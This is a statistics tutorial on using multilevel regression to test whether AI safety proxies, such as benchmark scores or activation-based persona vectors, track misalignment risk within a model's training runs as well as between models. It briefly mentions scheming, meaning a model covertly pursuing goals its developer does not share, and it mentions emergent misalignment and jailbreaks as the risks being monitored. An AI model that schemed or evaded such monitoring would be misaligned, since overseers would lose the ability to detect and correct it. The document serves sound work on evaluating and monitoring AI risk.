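# Multilevel models with random slopes for testing whether a safety proxy tracks risk within a model as well as between models

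## Why a proxy can rank models correctly and miss change within one model

A safety proxy is a score that is easy to obtain and stands in for a risk that is hard to measure. The score may be a benchmark result or a number computed from a network's internal activations. The risk may be the rate at which the network gives misaligned answers, which takes many conversations and careful grading to estimate. Multilevel regression is a family of statistical methods for grouped data, such as pupils in classes or repeated readings from one patient. It suits the testing of proxies because AI data are grouped too. Here, a *model* is one base or instruction-tuned network, a *run* is a training or fine-tuning process that starts from it, and a *checkpoint* is the saved state of the network at one step of a run. If proxy and risk are measured at every checkpoint, an analyst can estimate how they are related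 across models and how they are related as a single model changes, and these two relationships can differ, even in sign.

People want a proxy for two decisions. The first is which model to choose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who compares candidate models for an agent on one safety-benchmark score. For this decision, the proxy only needs to rank the candidates correctly. The second is whether to step in during training because a model is becoming more dangerous. Full testing at every checkpoint costs too much, so developers use cheaper tests in between. OpenAI describes a growing suite of automated evaluations for frequent testing, alongside slower expert-led "deep dives". An example safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets points during development that trigger lighter-touch and full evaluations.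 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists light-touch evaluations among the commitments in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Such monitoring can affect major training decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it assessed model behaviour in smaller-scale training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals that its developer does not share), and that outside assessors should also examine intermediate checkpoints.

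### What a correlation across models can support

Most validation of proxies compares different models. A high correlation across models is evidence that the proxy can help someone choose between them, but it is almost no evidence that the proxy can be used to monitor changes within one model. Models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these can move the proxy and the risk together. If differences in size produced the correlation across models, it would disappear within a fine-tuning run, because the model's size stays constant.

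General capability is an obvious possible confounder. Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models through four agent-safety benchmarks. On one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe, and its balanced accuracy (the average success rate on safe and unsafe sessions) had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A composite of two knowledge tests also correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In the same set of models, higher capability therefore went with both a better safety score and more misbehaviour on another measure. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) similarly warns, for the detection of faulty machines from their sound, that a change in a network's capacity can shift proxy and target in the same direction without establishing that the two are aligned.

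Even a proxy's ranking of models often rests on too little evidence. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models inconsistently, unlike capability benchmarks.

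A proxy could rank different models correctly but fail to predict change within one model, or the reverse. Some researchers already test these two uses separately, at least for capability proxies. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) first ranks 18 models from six families on held-out reasoning benchmarks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. A separate experiment extrapolates accuracy from early checkpoints over an 18-fold range of computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

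An invented example shows how severe the mismatch can be. The proxy is a score, with higher values meaning more dangerous, and the risk measure is the percentage of misaligned answers. Each of three models has three checkpoints, in order of training.

| Model | Proxy score | Misaligned answers (%) | Average proxy | Average risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 12, 10 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 24, 22, 20 | 9, 10, 11 | 22 | 10 |
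| C | 34, 32, 30 | 14, 15, 16 | 32 | 15 |

Choosing the model with the lowest proxy score gives model A, the safest of the three, whichever checkpoints are compared. Across all nine checkpoints, the proxy's correlation with the rate of misaligned answers is 0.92, which most people would consider excellent. Within each model, however, the proxy falls by four points while the rate of misaligned answers rises by two percentage points, so an alarm triggered by a rising proxy would never go off. The overall correlation is still high because 96% of the variation in the proxy is between models, so changes within a model barely affect it.

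### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population has the opposite sign within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, point out that it is a counterintuitive feature of aggregated data rather than a true paradox, and they extend the idea to differences between people and changes within one person. Their best-established example is speed and accuracy. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more errors when hurrying.

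The ecological fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a relation among group averages also holds for the individuals inside the groups. William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later researchers corrected it to −0.46). Among individuals the correlation was +0.12, meaning that immigrants were somewhat more often illiterate. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. It is the same mistake to infer from a correlation across models that a proxy will work as a monitor of one run.

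Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of random three-way tables showed a complete reversal, though they add that the figure depends heavily on how one generates the data. It is a weak guide to how often a proxy's relation to risk reverses within a model, because models from a handful of developers don't resemble random tables. It also counts only full reversals, and a proxy can fail as a monitor simply because it has no relation to risk within the model.

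The between-model relation also puts no limit on the within-model relation. *Investigating the Functional Utility of the Left Parietal ERP Old/New Effect*, a study of brain activity and memory, notes that any pattern within participants is compatible with any pattern between them. It gives the example of sleeping tablets. Heavy users sleep less than other people, but each of them sleeps more after taking a tablet. According to Kievit and colleagues, a group-level finding is sure to apply to individuals only if the data are *ergodic*, which means roughly that every individual follows the same process and that the process does not change over time. They call this a very strict requirement. A network in training seems unlikely to meet it, because training is meant to change the network.

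### Two published cases

In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) wanted a quick way to choose training languages for African languages with little labelled text. The outcome they wanted to predict, which is slower to measure, was transfer. They fine-tuned a network on one language, tested it on another, and recorded the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of targets found. One of their proxies was the *cosine gap*, which measures how much more alike the network's internal vectors are for sentences that translate each other than for sentences paired without regard to meaning. For the task of finding names in text, they had results from three networks, with 132 ordered language pairs for each.

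| Data | Rank correlation, gap and F1 | Points | Average gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks pooled | −0.18 | 396 | | |
| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 132 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 132 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 132 | 0.004 | 0.52 |

The relation reverses because AfriBERTa has by far the largest average gap and the worst average transfer, and this difference between models outweighs the positive relation within each model. Idris and colleagues attribute the differences in alignment to pretraining data and objectives, and conclude that one should never pool across models.

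Unlike in the invented case, the proxy here works within each network but misleads between them, so a reader who saw only the pooled figure would have discarded a useful proxy. The lower-level units are also language pairs, each with its own fine-tuning run, rather than successive checkpoints. Three averages are very few for estimating a between-model relation, but the study clearly shows that pooling can reverse the sign of a relation in real AI data.

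The second case is closer to the safety concern. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (October 2026) studied the faithfulness of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. They treated faithfulness as the answer's reliance on that reasoning. In one test, they replaced a single word of the reasoning with its antonym and recorded how far the log-probability of the model's original answer dropped. A large drop means the answer depended on the reasoning. They ran this test on four models, using the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, and examined whether confidence in the final answer correlates with reliance.

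In this study the groups are languages, not models, and the lower-level units are test items, not checkpoints. On knowledge questions, the correlation between a language's average confidence and how much its answers depended on the written reasoning was −0.97. Among items within a language it was −0.01. Confidence would therefore have ranked the eight languages almost perfectly but been useless for picking out which answers depended on their reasoning. Resck and colleagues see no contradiction, because if the cause belongs to the language (the models know less in Yoruba than in English), it should produce an association between languages but none between single items.

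They repeated the comparison over 216 combinations of measure, intervention and question type. The average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. This contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because eight points drawn from two unrelated normal variables have an average absolute correlation of about 0.31 by chance, while correlations over hundreds of items have a chance level close to zero. The −0.97 is far too strong to be explained this way. Within languages, the models' own answers had a median probability of 1.00, so confidence barely varied over many items, and a narrow range moves a correlation towards zero. But the average within-language slope was also about zero, which a narrow range does not so easily explain.

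*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) correlated several proxy metrics with generalization across pre-training checkpoints. A few metrics reached moderate correlations, above 0.5. But the same metric could have a strong positive correlation at one layer of the network and a strong negative one at another, and checkpoints that generalized well received both high and low scores. Although these metrics are proxies for capability rather than risk, the results show that a proxy can stop tracking its target within a single model's training.

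### The statistics that the test needs

A correlation describes how tightly points follow a trend, on a scale from −1 to 1. (A rank correlation, like most of those above, does this for the order of the scores.) Someone who monitors a model also wants to know how much risk goes with a given rise in the proxy, and for that one needs a *regression slope*. Simple regression fits a line,

$$\text{risk}_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{proxy}_i + e_i,$$

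where $b_0$ is the intercept, $b_1$ is the slope and $e_i$ is the residual, the part of observation $i$ that the line misses. The usual method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For the invented data the slope through the three model averages is +0.5, or half a percentage point of risk per point of proxy. Inside each model it is −0.5. A line through all nine checkpoints has a slope of +0.46, which describes neither relation properly, though it sits close to the between-model one.

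Every estimated slope has a *standard error*, which is the typical distance the estimate would move if one repeated the study on a fresh sample. In large samples, the range within two standard errors of the estimate would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error depends on what the sample consists of. In another part of their study, Resck and colleagues relate faithfulness to the amount of text available in each language, and they note that they have evidence from only eight languages, however many answers they average for each. They therefore compared their slope with the slopes from all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight amounts of text to the eight languages. Similarly, the uncertainty in a safety proxy's between-model slope depends mainly on the number of models, so a thousand extra checkpoints from the same three models would leave the slope almost as uncertain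 as before.

Multilevel regression makes the grouping explicit. With $j$ for the model and $i$ for the checkpoint, a basic version is

$$\text{risk}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{proxy}_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2), \quad e_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_e^2).$$

The new term $u_j$ is how far model $j$ lies above or below the common line at all its checkpoints. The variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are *variance components*, which measure the scatter between models and between checkpoints of one model, respectively. Fitting the equation to the invented data without the proxy gives components for risk of about 24.7 and 1 (in squared percentage points), so nearly all the variation in risk is between models. The equation can also include a variance component for runs.

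Here $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are *fixed effects*, single unknown numbers that hold for every model. The $u_j$ are *random effects*, meaning that the analyst treats them as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. They are called random intercepts because they shift the level of the line, and a slope can vary from model to model in the same way. The practical reason to use random effects is that a distribution over models provides information about a new model D, which separate constants for models A, B and C would not.

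The term "fixed effects" has a second meaning, and the two cause endless confusion. Economists, and Resck and colleagues with them, use it for a regression that gives each group a constant of its own. Theirs has the form

$$\bar y_{ms\ell} = \alpha_m + \gamma_s + \beta\,\mathrm{RL}_\ell + \varepsilon_{ms\ell},$$

with $\bar y$ for average faithfulness, $\alpha_m$ a constant for each model, $\gamma_s$ one for each subject area, and $\mathrm{RL}_\ell$ the logarithm of the amount of text in language $\ell$. The constants absorb whatever is stable about a model or a subject, so that only differences within them inform $\beta$. The random-intercept version does not do this for free. It assumes that the $u_j$ are unrelated to the proxy. If larger models have both higher proxy scores and higher risk, the assumption fails and $\beta_1$ comes out as a blend of the between-model and within-model slopes,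 unless one first separates them by centering, which means subtracting each model's average proxy score from its own scores.

Neither slope establishes causation by itself. Size, data and developer can produce a between-model slope even if nothing else links the proxy to the risk. The within-model slope is safer in one respect, because it excludes the effects of anything constant about the model. It can still reflect whatever changes during training, such as the number of steps, the data mixture and the learning rate. If both scores happen to rise as training goes on, the within-model slope will be positive even when they have nothing else in common. Idris and colleagues make the same reservation about their positive correlations inside each network, since linguistic similarity or shared vocabulary may drive both the cosine gap and the transfer. The proxy can still be used for monitoring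 as long as the common driver keeps moving both quantities. But if a developer trains a model to lower its proxy score, the training changes the proxy directly, and the slope gives no assurance that the risk will also fall.

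## Arranging the data: checkpoints, runs and models

The regression needs a table with one row for each checkpoint that has both a proxy measurement and a risk measurement. The table below uses invented data for two models. Each model has one fine-tuning run on bad medical advice and one on maths problems, with three saved checkpoints per run.

| Model | Run | Seed | Fine-tuning dataset | Step | Proxy | Misaligned answers (%) | Prompts scored |
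|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1 | Medical | 100 | 26 | 9 | 200 |
| A | A1 | 1 | Medical | 200 | 24 | 10 | 200 |
| A | A1 | 1 | Medical | 300 | 22 | 11 | 200 |
| A | A2 | 1 | Maths | 100 | 18 | 1 | 200 |
| A | A2 | 1 | Maths | 200 | 16 | 2 | 200 |
| A | A2 | 1 | Maths | 300 | 14 | 3 | 200 |
| B | B1 | 1 | Medical | 100 | 36 | 9 | 200 |
| B | B1 | 1 | Medical | 200 | 34 | 10 | 200 |
| B | B1 | 1 | Medical | 300 | 32 | 11 | 200 |
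| B | B2 | 1 | Maths | 100 | 28 | 1 | 200 |
| B | B2 | 1 | Maths | 200 | 26 | 2 | 200 |
| B | B2 | 1 | Maths | 300 | 24 | 3 | 200 |

The first row shows model A after 100 steps of training on bad medical advice. Its proxy score is 26, and 9% of its answers to 200 prompts are misaligned. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The table has no row for step 0 because every run of a model starts from the same network, and copying that network's row into each run would count one measurement several times.

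The table should include the number of prompts, because that number can change the result a lot. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They correlated the training loss of these runs with a judge's score for how well aligned the answers were. On a set of harmfulness questions, the correlation was 0.44 with 24 prompts and 0.84 with 320. A different set of 24 prompts gave 0.83, so the choice of prompts also matters. They used three language models as judges but did not mix them within a comparison. A table that does mix judges should also have a column for the judge.

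For an activation measure, the analyst should also record which network the measuring direction came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed such directions through training and found an apparent rise in an "evil" trait after supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, the rise probably appeared because the direction was easier to extract from an instruction-tuned network, not because the trait had grown.

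### Three relations and the decisions they inform

These twelve rows contain three different relations between proxy and risk.

| Relation | What one compares | Slope in the invented data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | The averages of A and B | 0 | Which model to use |
| Between runs of one model | The averages of A1 and A2, or of B1 and B2 | +1 | Which dataset, settings or finished fine-tune to accept |
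| Between checkpoints of one run | The three rows of A1, and so on | −0.5 | Whether to stop a run or order a full evaluation |

This proxy does not help in choosing between A and B. It is correctly higher for the more dangerous dataset, but it falls during each run while the risk rises. Pooling the six checkpoints of each model gives a within-model slope of +0.79, because the differences between runs are much larger than the changes within them. That slope would wrongly suggest that the proxy is useful for monitoring risk during a run.

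Authors often call any of these relations "within" or "across", so a reader has to check what each point in the correlation stands for. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, make this fairly easy. They wanted to track a model's abilities during training without the slow tests in which it writes out its answers. As a faster substitute, they had the model choose among ready-made answers by their probability, or they recorded the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) that it gave to the right answer. This cut computing time by a factor of 35 on average.

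They tested eight open models at checkpoints from about 20 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, though not every model trained that long. For what they call intra-model agreement, they computed a correlation over each model's checkpoints and averaged the eight results. They also computed one correlation over the pooled checkpoints from all eight models. For cross-model agreement, they averaged each model's scores over its checkpoints and correlated the resulting model rankings.

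| Slow test | Cheap stand-in | Average correlation inside a model | All checkpoints pooled | Rank correlation of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | Multiple choice | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| SQuAD (reading) | BoolQ, a yes/no reading test | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| SQuAD (reading) | Log-likelihood of the right answer | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

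Hangya and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice versions can both follow a model's progress and rank different models, and their figures support this for most of them. BoolQ is an exception, because it follows a model's progress on SQuAD quite well but gives no usable ranking of models. The log-likelihood seems to rank models but barely follows their progress. These are capability tests, and they left safety out because they thought the models were too small for it, but a safety proxy could also do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

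Differences between models also affect the pooled correlation, so it isn't really an intra-model figure, although the paper classes it as one. This is how BoolQ can score 0.79 within models and 0.09 overall. The ranking also depends on which checkpoints go into each average. The three Pythia models contribute five checkpoints each, ending at 300 billion tokens, while OLMo-2 contributes nine, ending at 4 trillion.

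The rankings may cover only five models, not the eight the paper states. Except for averages over programming languages, every rank correlation the paper reports between a slow test and its stand-in is a multiple of 0.1, as it would be for five models with no ties. The reported p-values also fit five models, not eight. With so few models, a rank correlation of −0.30 is almost uninformative.

Hangya and colleagues have one run per model, so they cannot say anything about differences between runs. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, study exactly that relation. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which follows their recipe, prompts a model to give answers with and without the trait and subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other:

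$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Chen and colleagues correlate how far fine-tuning shifts the activations along this direction with how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the trait. Each point is a different fine-tuned version of a model. A high correlation therefore supports screening datasets or finished fine-tunes, but it doesn't show whether the shift tracks the trait from step to step within one run.

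*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of one base network, nearly all trained on different traits, and found that their activations had all drifted partly in the same direction. This shared drift made up about half the length (norm) of each shift. If a persona vector points partly along that direction, the drift adds roughly the same amount to every finished run's score and hardly affects comparisons between runs. But within a run the drift builds up from zero, so the proxy can rise even if the trait doesn't change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used an "evil" vector to flag dangerous checkpoints. The vector missed only 3.7% of them but falsely flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, perhaps partly because of drift.

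Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, claim that their score is valid both between and within models. It measures how far apart a model's internal trajectories lie for different kinds of conversation, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and ordinary chat. To test the score between models, they rank more than 40 models both by the score and by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and grade its answers. They report that the two rankings agree strongly.

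Lin and colleagues' within-model evidence comes from a single base network, which they do not name. They fine-tuned it with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some runs rewarded safe answers and others harmful ones, and the runs also differed in which parts of the network they changed and by how much. During training, Lin and colleagues tracked their score, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of refusals. The correlations between the score and these rates have consistent signs in all groups of layers and in both directions of training. However, the paper shows the size of the correlations only in a heat map and does not say whether they were calculated separately for each run.

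Lin and colleagues also call the score a robust early warning. In the safety-rewarding runs, the separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals moved before the refusal rate in 74% of cases, by a median of 4.4 steps. But it showed no overall lead on the rate of unsafe answers, which matters more. It moved first in 45% of cases and later in 48%.

The two halves of the N-GLARE study also use different proxies and different risk measures. The ranking of models uses a composite of two ratios built from the separation scores, while the training curves use the separation scores themselves. The study therefore offers some evidence about whether the proxy tracks risk between checkpoints of one network, but it cannot show whether the slope is similar in another.

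### Nested and crossed factors

A factor is *nested* in another if each of its levels occurs under only one level of the other. Runs are nested in models, since A1 starts from model A and has no counterpart in B. Seeds are nested in a combination of model and dataset: seed 1 in A1 and seed 1 in B1 share a label and usually nothing more. (If the seed also selects the training examples and every model gets the same selection, the runs do have something in common, and the selection needs its own column.)

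Datasets are usually *crossed* with models, meaning that several models share the same dataset. The medical data in the invented table may raise the risk in both A and B, which would make A1 and B1 similar even though they belong to different models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has both nested and crossed groups in one analysis of 29,923 results. Each task is nested in one of nine benchmarks, while 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) are crossed with the benchmarks. Many of the combinations have few results.

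Models and datasets are often incompletely crossed. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a general Qwen model on five datasets and its coding counterpart on only three of them. A regression can handle these gaps, but if only one model was trained on a dataset, the dataset's effect can't be separated from that model's particular response to it.

With $m$ for the model, $d$ for the dataset, $s$ for the seed and $t$ for the checkpoint, the random-intercept equation becomes

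$$\text{risk}_{mdst} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{proxy}_{mdst} + u_m + v_d + w_{md} + r_{mds} + e_{mdst}.$$

Here $u_m$ is the model's general level of risk, $v_d$ is the dataset's effect on all models, and $w_{md}$ is the extra effect of that dataset on that model. The effect specific to the run is $r_{mds}$, and $e_{mdst}$ is the checkpoint's residual. The single slope $\beta_1$ mixes the three relations until centering separates them.

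In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the random part reads

`(1 | model) + (1 | dataset) + (1 | model:dataset) + (1 | model:dataset:seed)`

Each bracketed term adds a random intercept for every level of the grouping after the bar, and the colon joins labels so that seed 1 under model A is distinct from seed 1 under model B. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses the same notation for questions nested in clusters and stresses that the cluster term cannot replace the nested term. Dropping the last bracketed term here would be the equivalent mistake, because it would treat three checkpoints of one run as if they came from three separate runs.

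The invented table has only one seed per model and dataset, so $w_{md}$ and $r_{mds}$ always occur together, and no method can separate a model's response to a dataset from random variation between runs. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, omits its highest-order interaction for a similar reason. It has one observation per combination, so that interaction can't be separated from noise. Running a second seed for at least some combinations solves the problem.

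An analyst with only a few datasets may prefer to give each its own constant instead of a random effect, but this can remove the relationship being tested. In the invented table, constants for models and datasets together account for all the differences in average proxy between runs, so the between-run slope of +1 cannot be estimated and only the slope of −0.5 between checkpoints is left. Testing whether the proxy can pick out a dangerous dataset requires keeping the differences between datasets in the analysis.

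### Successive releases of a product

Successive releases of a commercial model, such as version 2 and version 3, should be entered as separate models rather than as checkpoints of one run, unless the developer documents that one continued training from the weights of the other. A new release may have a new architecture, new training data or a fresh start from random weights, so the difference between versions can include much that never changes within a run.

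Lin and colleagues follow this rule by listing versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral's 7B model separately, and Hangya and colleagues do the same with OLMo and OLMo-2. Releases from one product line still tend to resemble each other, so ten models from two product lines contain less information than ten unrelated ones. A column for the product line lets the regression account for this. *AI Cartography* (2026) similarly models benchmark results with random effects for a model's contributor and for its architecture.

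Training stages within one model are a harder case. Hangya and colleagues treat the three training phases of the Crystal model as one run, which is reasonable because each phase continues from the last. But the training data may change between phases, and the proxy or the risk can jump at that boundary. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that undesirable personas in OLMo-3 were suppressed mainly during preference optimization. A slope fitted across such a boundary mostly describes the jump, so the table should record each checkpoint's stage, and the analyst should check whether the slope also holds within each stage.

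### Choosing checkpoints and runs so that the proxy varies

A within-model slope needs movement in the proxy inside the model. For one run with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}},$$

where $x_t$ is the proxy at checkpoint $t$ and $\bar x$ is its average over the run. In run A1 the scores are 26, 24 and 22, and the sum of squares is 8. Scores of 28, 24 and 20 would give 32 and halve the standard error. A fourth checkpoint with a score of 24 would add nothing to the sum, and if the proxy never moved, the sum would be zero and there would be no slope to estimate.

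When checkpoints are evenly spaced, most of them can add little information. Under full fine-tuning, the activation drift that Nghiem and colleagues measured had levelled off by step 10, so later checkpoints would add almost no variation. It is better to save many checkpoints early and fewer later, as Hangya and colleagues did on the much longer scale of pre-training.

Because the proxy takes few resources to measure, researchers can also score every checkpoint on it first, then measure risk only at a selection that covers the proxy's whole range. Selecting checkpoints by proxy score does not bias the slope if the relation is a straight line, but selecting them by risk, for example by keeping only those with conspicuous misalignment, generally does.

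A single large change between checkpoints can also dominate the result. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared predicted with measured changes in an activation trait between successive checkpoints within each of three runs. The correlation averaged 0.9993 across the runs. Without the first interval, from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 3, it fell to 0.897, and the spread of the three runs' slopes grew about fivefold. The relation held, but most of the apparent precision had come from one interval, so refitting any within-run slope without its largest step is a useful check.

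Using several runs per model can add variation that is missing among the checkpoints of one run. Lin and colleagues trained one model towards safe answers and again towards harmful ones, which gives both proxy and risk a wide range. The runs should also include harmless datasets, ideally some that change the proxy a good deal, since otherwise the analysis cannot detect a proxy that responds to any fine-tuning, harmful or not. Every model should get the same datasets, or a difference in slope between two models may only reflect their training data. If the proxy is meant to raise an alarm during training, the data also need variation within runs. Before measuring risk, the analyst should score a few checkpoints twice on the proxy, using different prompts, and compare the difference between the scores with the proxy's change over a run. If the two are about the same size, the run needs to be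 longer, the training stronger or the proxy less noisy.

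## Splitting the proxy score into within-model and between-model parts

A regression with a single proxy slope can't say separately how well the proxy ranks models and how well it follows one of them. It needs two predictors, both of which come from the same score. For checkpoint $i$ of model $j$, the proxy score $x_{ij}$ is the model's average plus a departure from that average:

$$x_{ij} = \bar x_j + (x_{ij} - \bar x_j).$$

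The average $\bar x_j$ is the same at every checkpoint of a model, so it can only explain differences between models. The departure averages zero in every model, so it can only explain changes within one. If each part has its own slope, the result is the *within-between* regression,

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar x_j + \beta_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_j) + u_j + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the risk measure, $\beta_B$ the between-model slope and $\beta_W$ the within-model slope. The terms $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$ are as before. The two predictors are uncorrelated, because the departures sum to zero in each model, so neither slope contaminates the other.

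An equivalent form goes back to a 1978 article by the economist Yair Mundlak. It keeps the raw score and adds the model average as a second predictor:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,x_{ij} + \beta_C\,\bar x_j + u_j + e_{ij}.$$

Multiplying out the within-between equation gives $\beta_W x_{ij} + (\beta_B - \beta_W)\,\bar x_j$, so $\beta_C = \beta_B - \beta_W$. Statisticians call $\beta_C$ the *contextual effect*. It is the difference in risk between two checkpoints that have the same raw proxy score but come from models whose average proxy scores differ by one unit.

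If the contextual effect is far from zero, the same raw proxy score goes with different risks in different models, so a single alarm threshold will not work for all of them. This makes the effect useful for a safety proxy, although Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, consider it fairly meaningless for repeated measurements, since a measurement can't move from one individual to another.

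### Nine checkpoints worked through

In this invented example, $x$ is a proxy on which higher scores are supposed to mean more danger, and $y$ is the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | x | y | Average x | Average y | x minus its average | Slope inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 10, 8 | 2 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 | −2 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 17, 16, 15 | 5 | 16 | −1, 0, 1 | −1 |
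| C | 7, 8, 9 | 22, 22, 22 | 8 | 22 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |

From one model to the next, the average proxy rises by 3 and the average risk by 6, so the between slope is +2. The within slope is −1, the average of the slopes inside the three models, which count equally because the proxy has the same spread in each. The contextual effect is 2 − (−1) = 3. The fitted line is $y = 6 + 2\bar x_j - (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)$, or in Mundlak's form $y = 6 - x_{ij} + 3\bar x_j$. For a raw score of 5, this line predicts 7% misaligned answers in model A, 16% in B and 25% in C, although the predictions for A and C extrapolate beyond those models' observed scores.

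We can also split the sums that a pooled regression uses on these data. With $x$ and $y$ measured from their overall averages of 5 and 16, the least-squares slope is the sum of their products divided by the sum of squares of $x$. The model averages of $x$ differ from 5 by −3, 0 and 3, and each counts for three checkpoints, so the between-model sum of squares is 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. The within-model sum of squares is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for each model, or 6 in total.

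| Part of the variation | Sum of squares of x | Sum of products of x and y | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 54 | 108 | +2 |
| Within models | 6 | −6 | −1 |
| All nine checkpoints | 60 | 102 | +1.7 |

The pooled slope is 102/60, which is also

$$1.7 = \tfrac{54}{60}\times 2 + \tfrac{6}{60}\times(-1) = 0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times(-1).$$

The weight 0.9 is the share of the proxy's variance that lies between models. Bell and colleagues note that the slope of any regression that ignores the grouping is an average of the between and within slopes, weighted by their variance shares. These weights depend on how different the chosen models are and how far each one moved in training, neither of which reflects the quality of the proxy.

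The pooled correlation is about 0.88. Yaremych and Preacher (2024), in *Understanding the Consequences of Collinearity for Multilevel Models*, give a formula that splits a correlation in the same way:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{s_x s_y}\;r_B + \sqrt{(1-s_x)(1-s_y)}\;r_W.$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the shares of variance between models, 0.90 for the proxy and 0.96 for the risk. The correlation of the model averages, $r_B$, is 1, and the correlation within models, $r_W$, is −0.77. The formula gives 0.93 × 1 + 0.067 × (−0.77) = 0.88. Because $r_W$ has a weight of only 0.067, the pooled correlation would be between 0.86 and 0.99 for any value of $r_W$ from −1 to +1.

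A within-model correlation requires centering both variables. The correlation between the centered proxy and the raw risk is only −0.16 here, because the large differences in risk between models pull it toward zero. The slope is −1 whether or not risk is centered.

### Raw scores, grand means and z-scores

A random intercept with the raw proxy leaves the two slopes blended. Bell and colleagues give the blend as

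$$\hat\beta = \frac{w_W\,\hat\beta_W + w_B\,\hat\beta_B}{w_W + w_B}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\text{SE}^2},$$

so each slope counts in proportion to its precision. The standard errors depend on the variances that the software estimates for this regression. There are usually many more checkpoints than models, so the blend tends to lie close to the within slope.

On the nine points, lme4's default method gives a slope of −0.91, which is fairly close to the within slope, but the output doesn't show that the between slope is +2. Someone who used this result to choose a model would look for a high proxy score and pick C, the most dangerous of the three. The data violate the assumption that the random intercepts are unrelated to the proxy. With a slope of −0.91, the three models' lines have intercepts of about 12, 21 and 29, which rise with their average proxy scores.

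*Centering Predictor Variables in Cross-Sectional Multilevel Models* (Enders and Tofighi, 2007) shows the same thing in a larger artificial data set of 300 workgroups with 40 employees each. The slope of well-being on working hours was −0.29 within groups and −0.61 between them. A reader who saw only the unsplit slope, −0.31, would not know that the slope between groups was about twice as steep.

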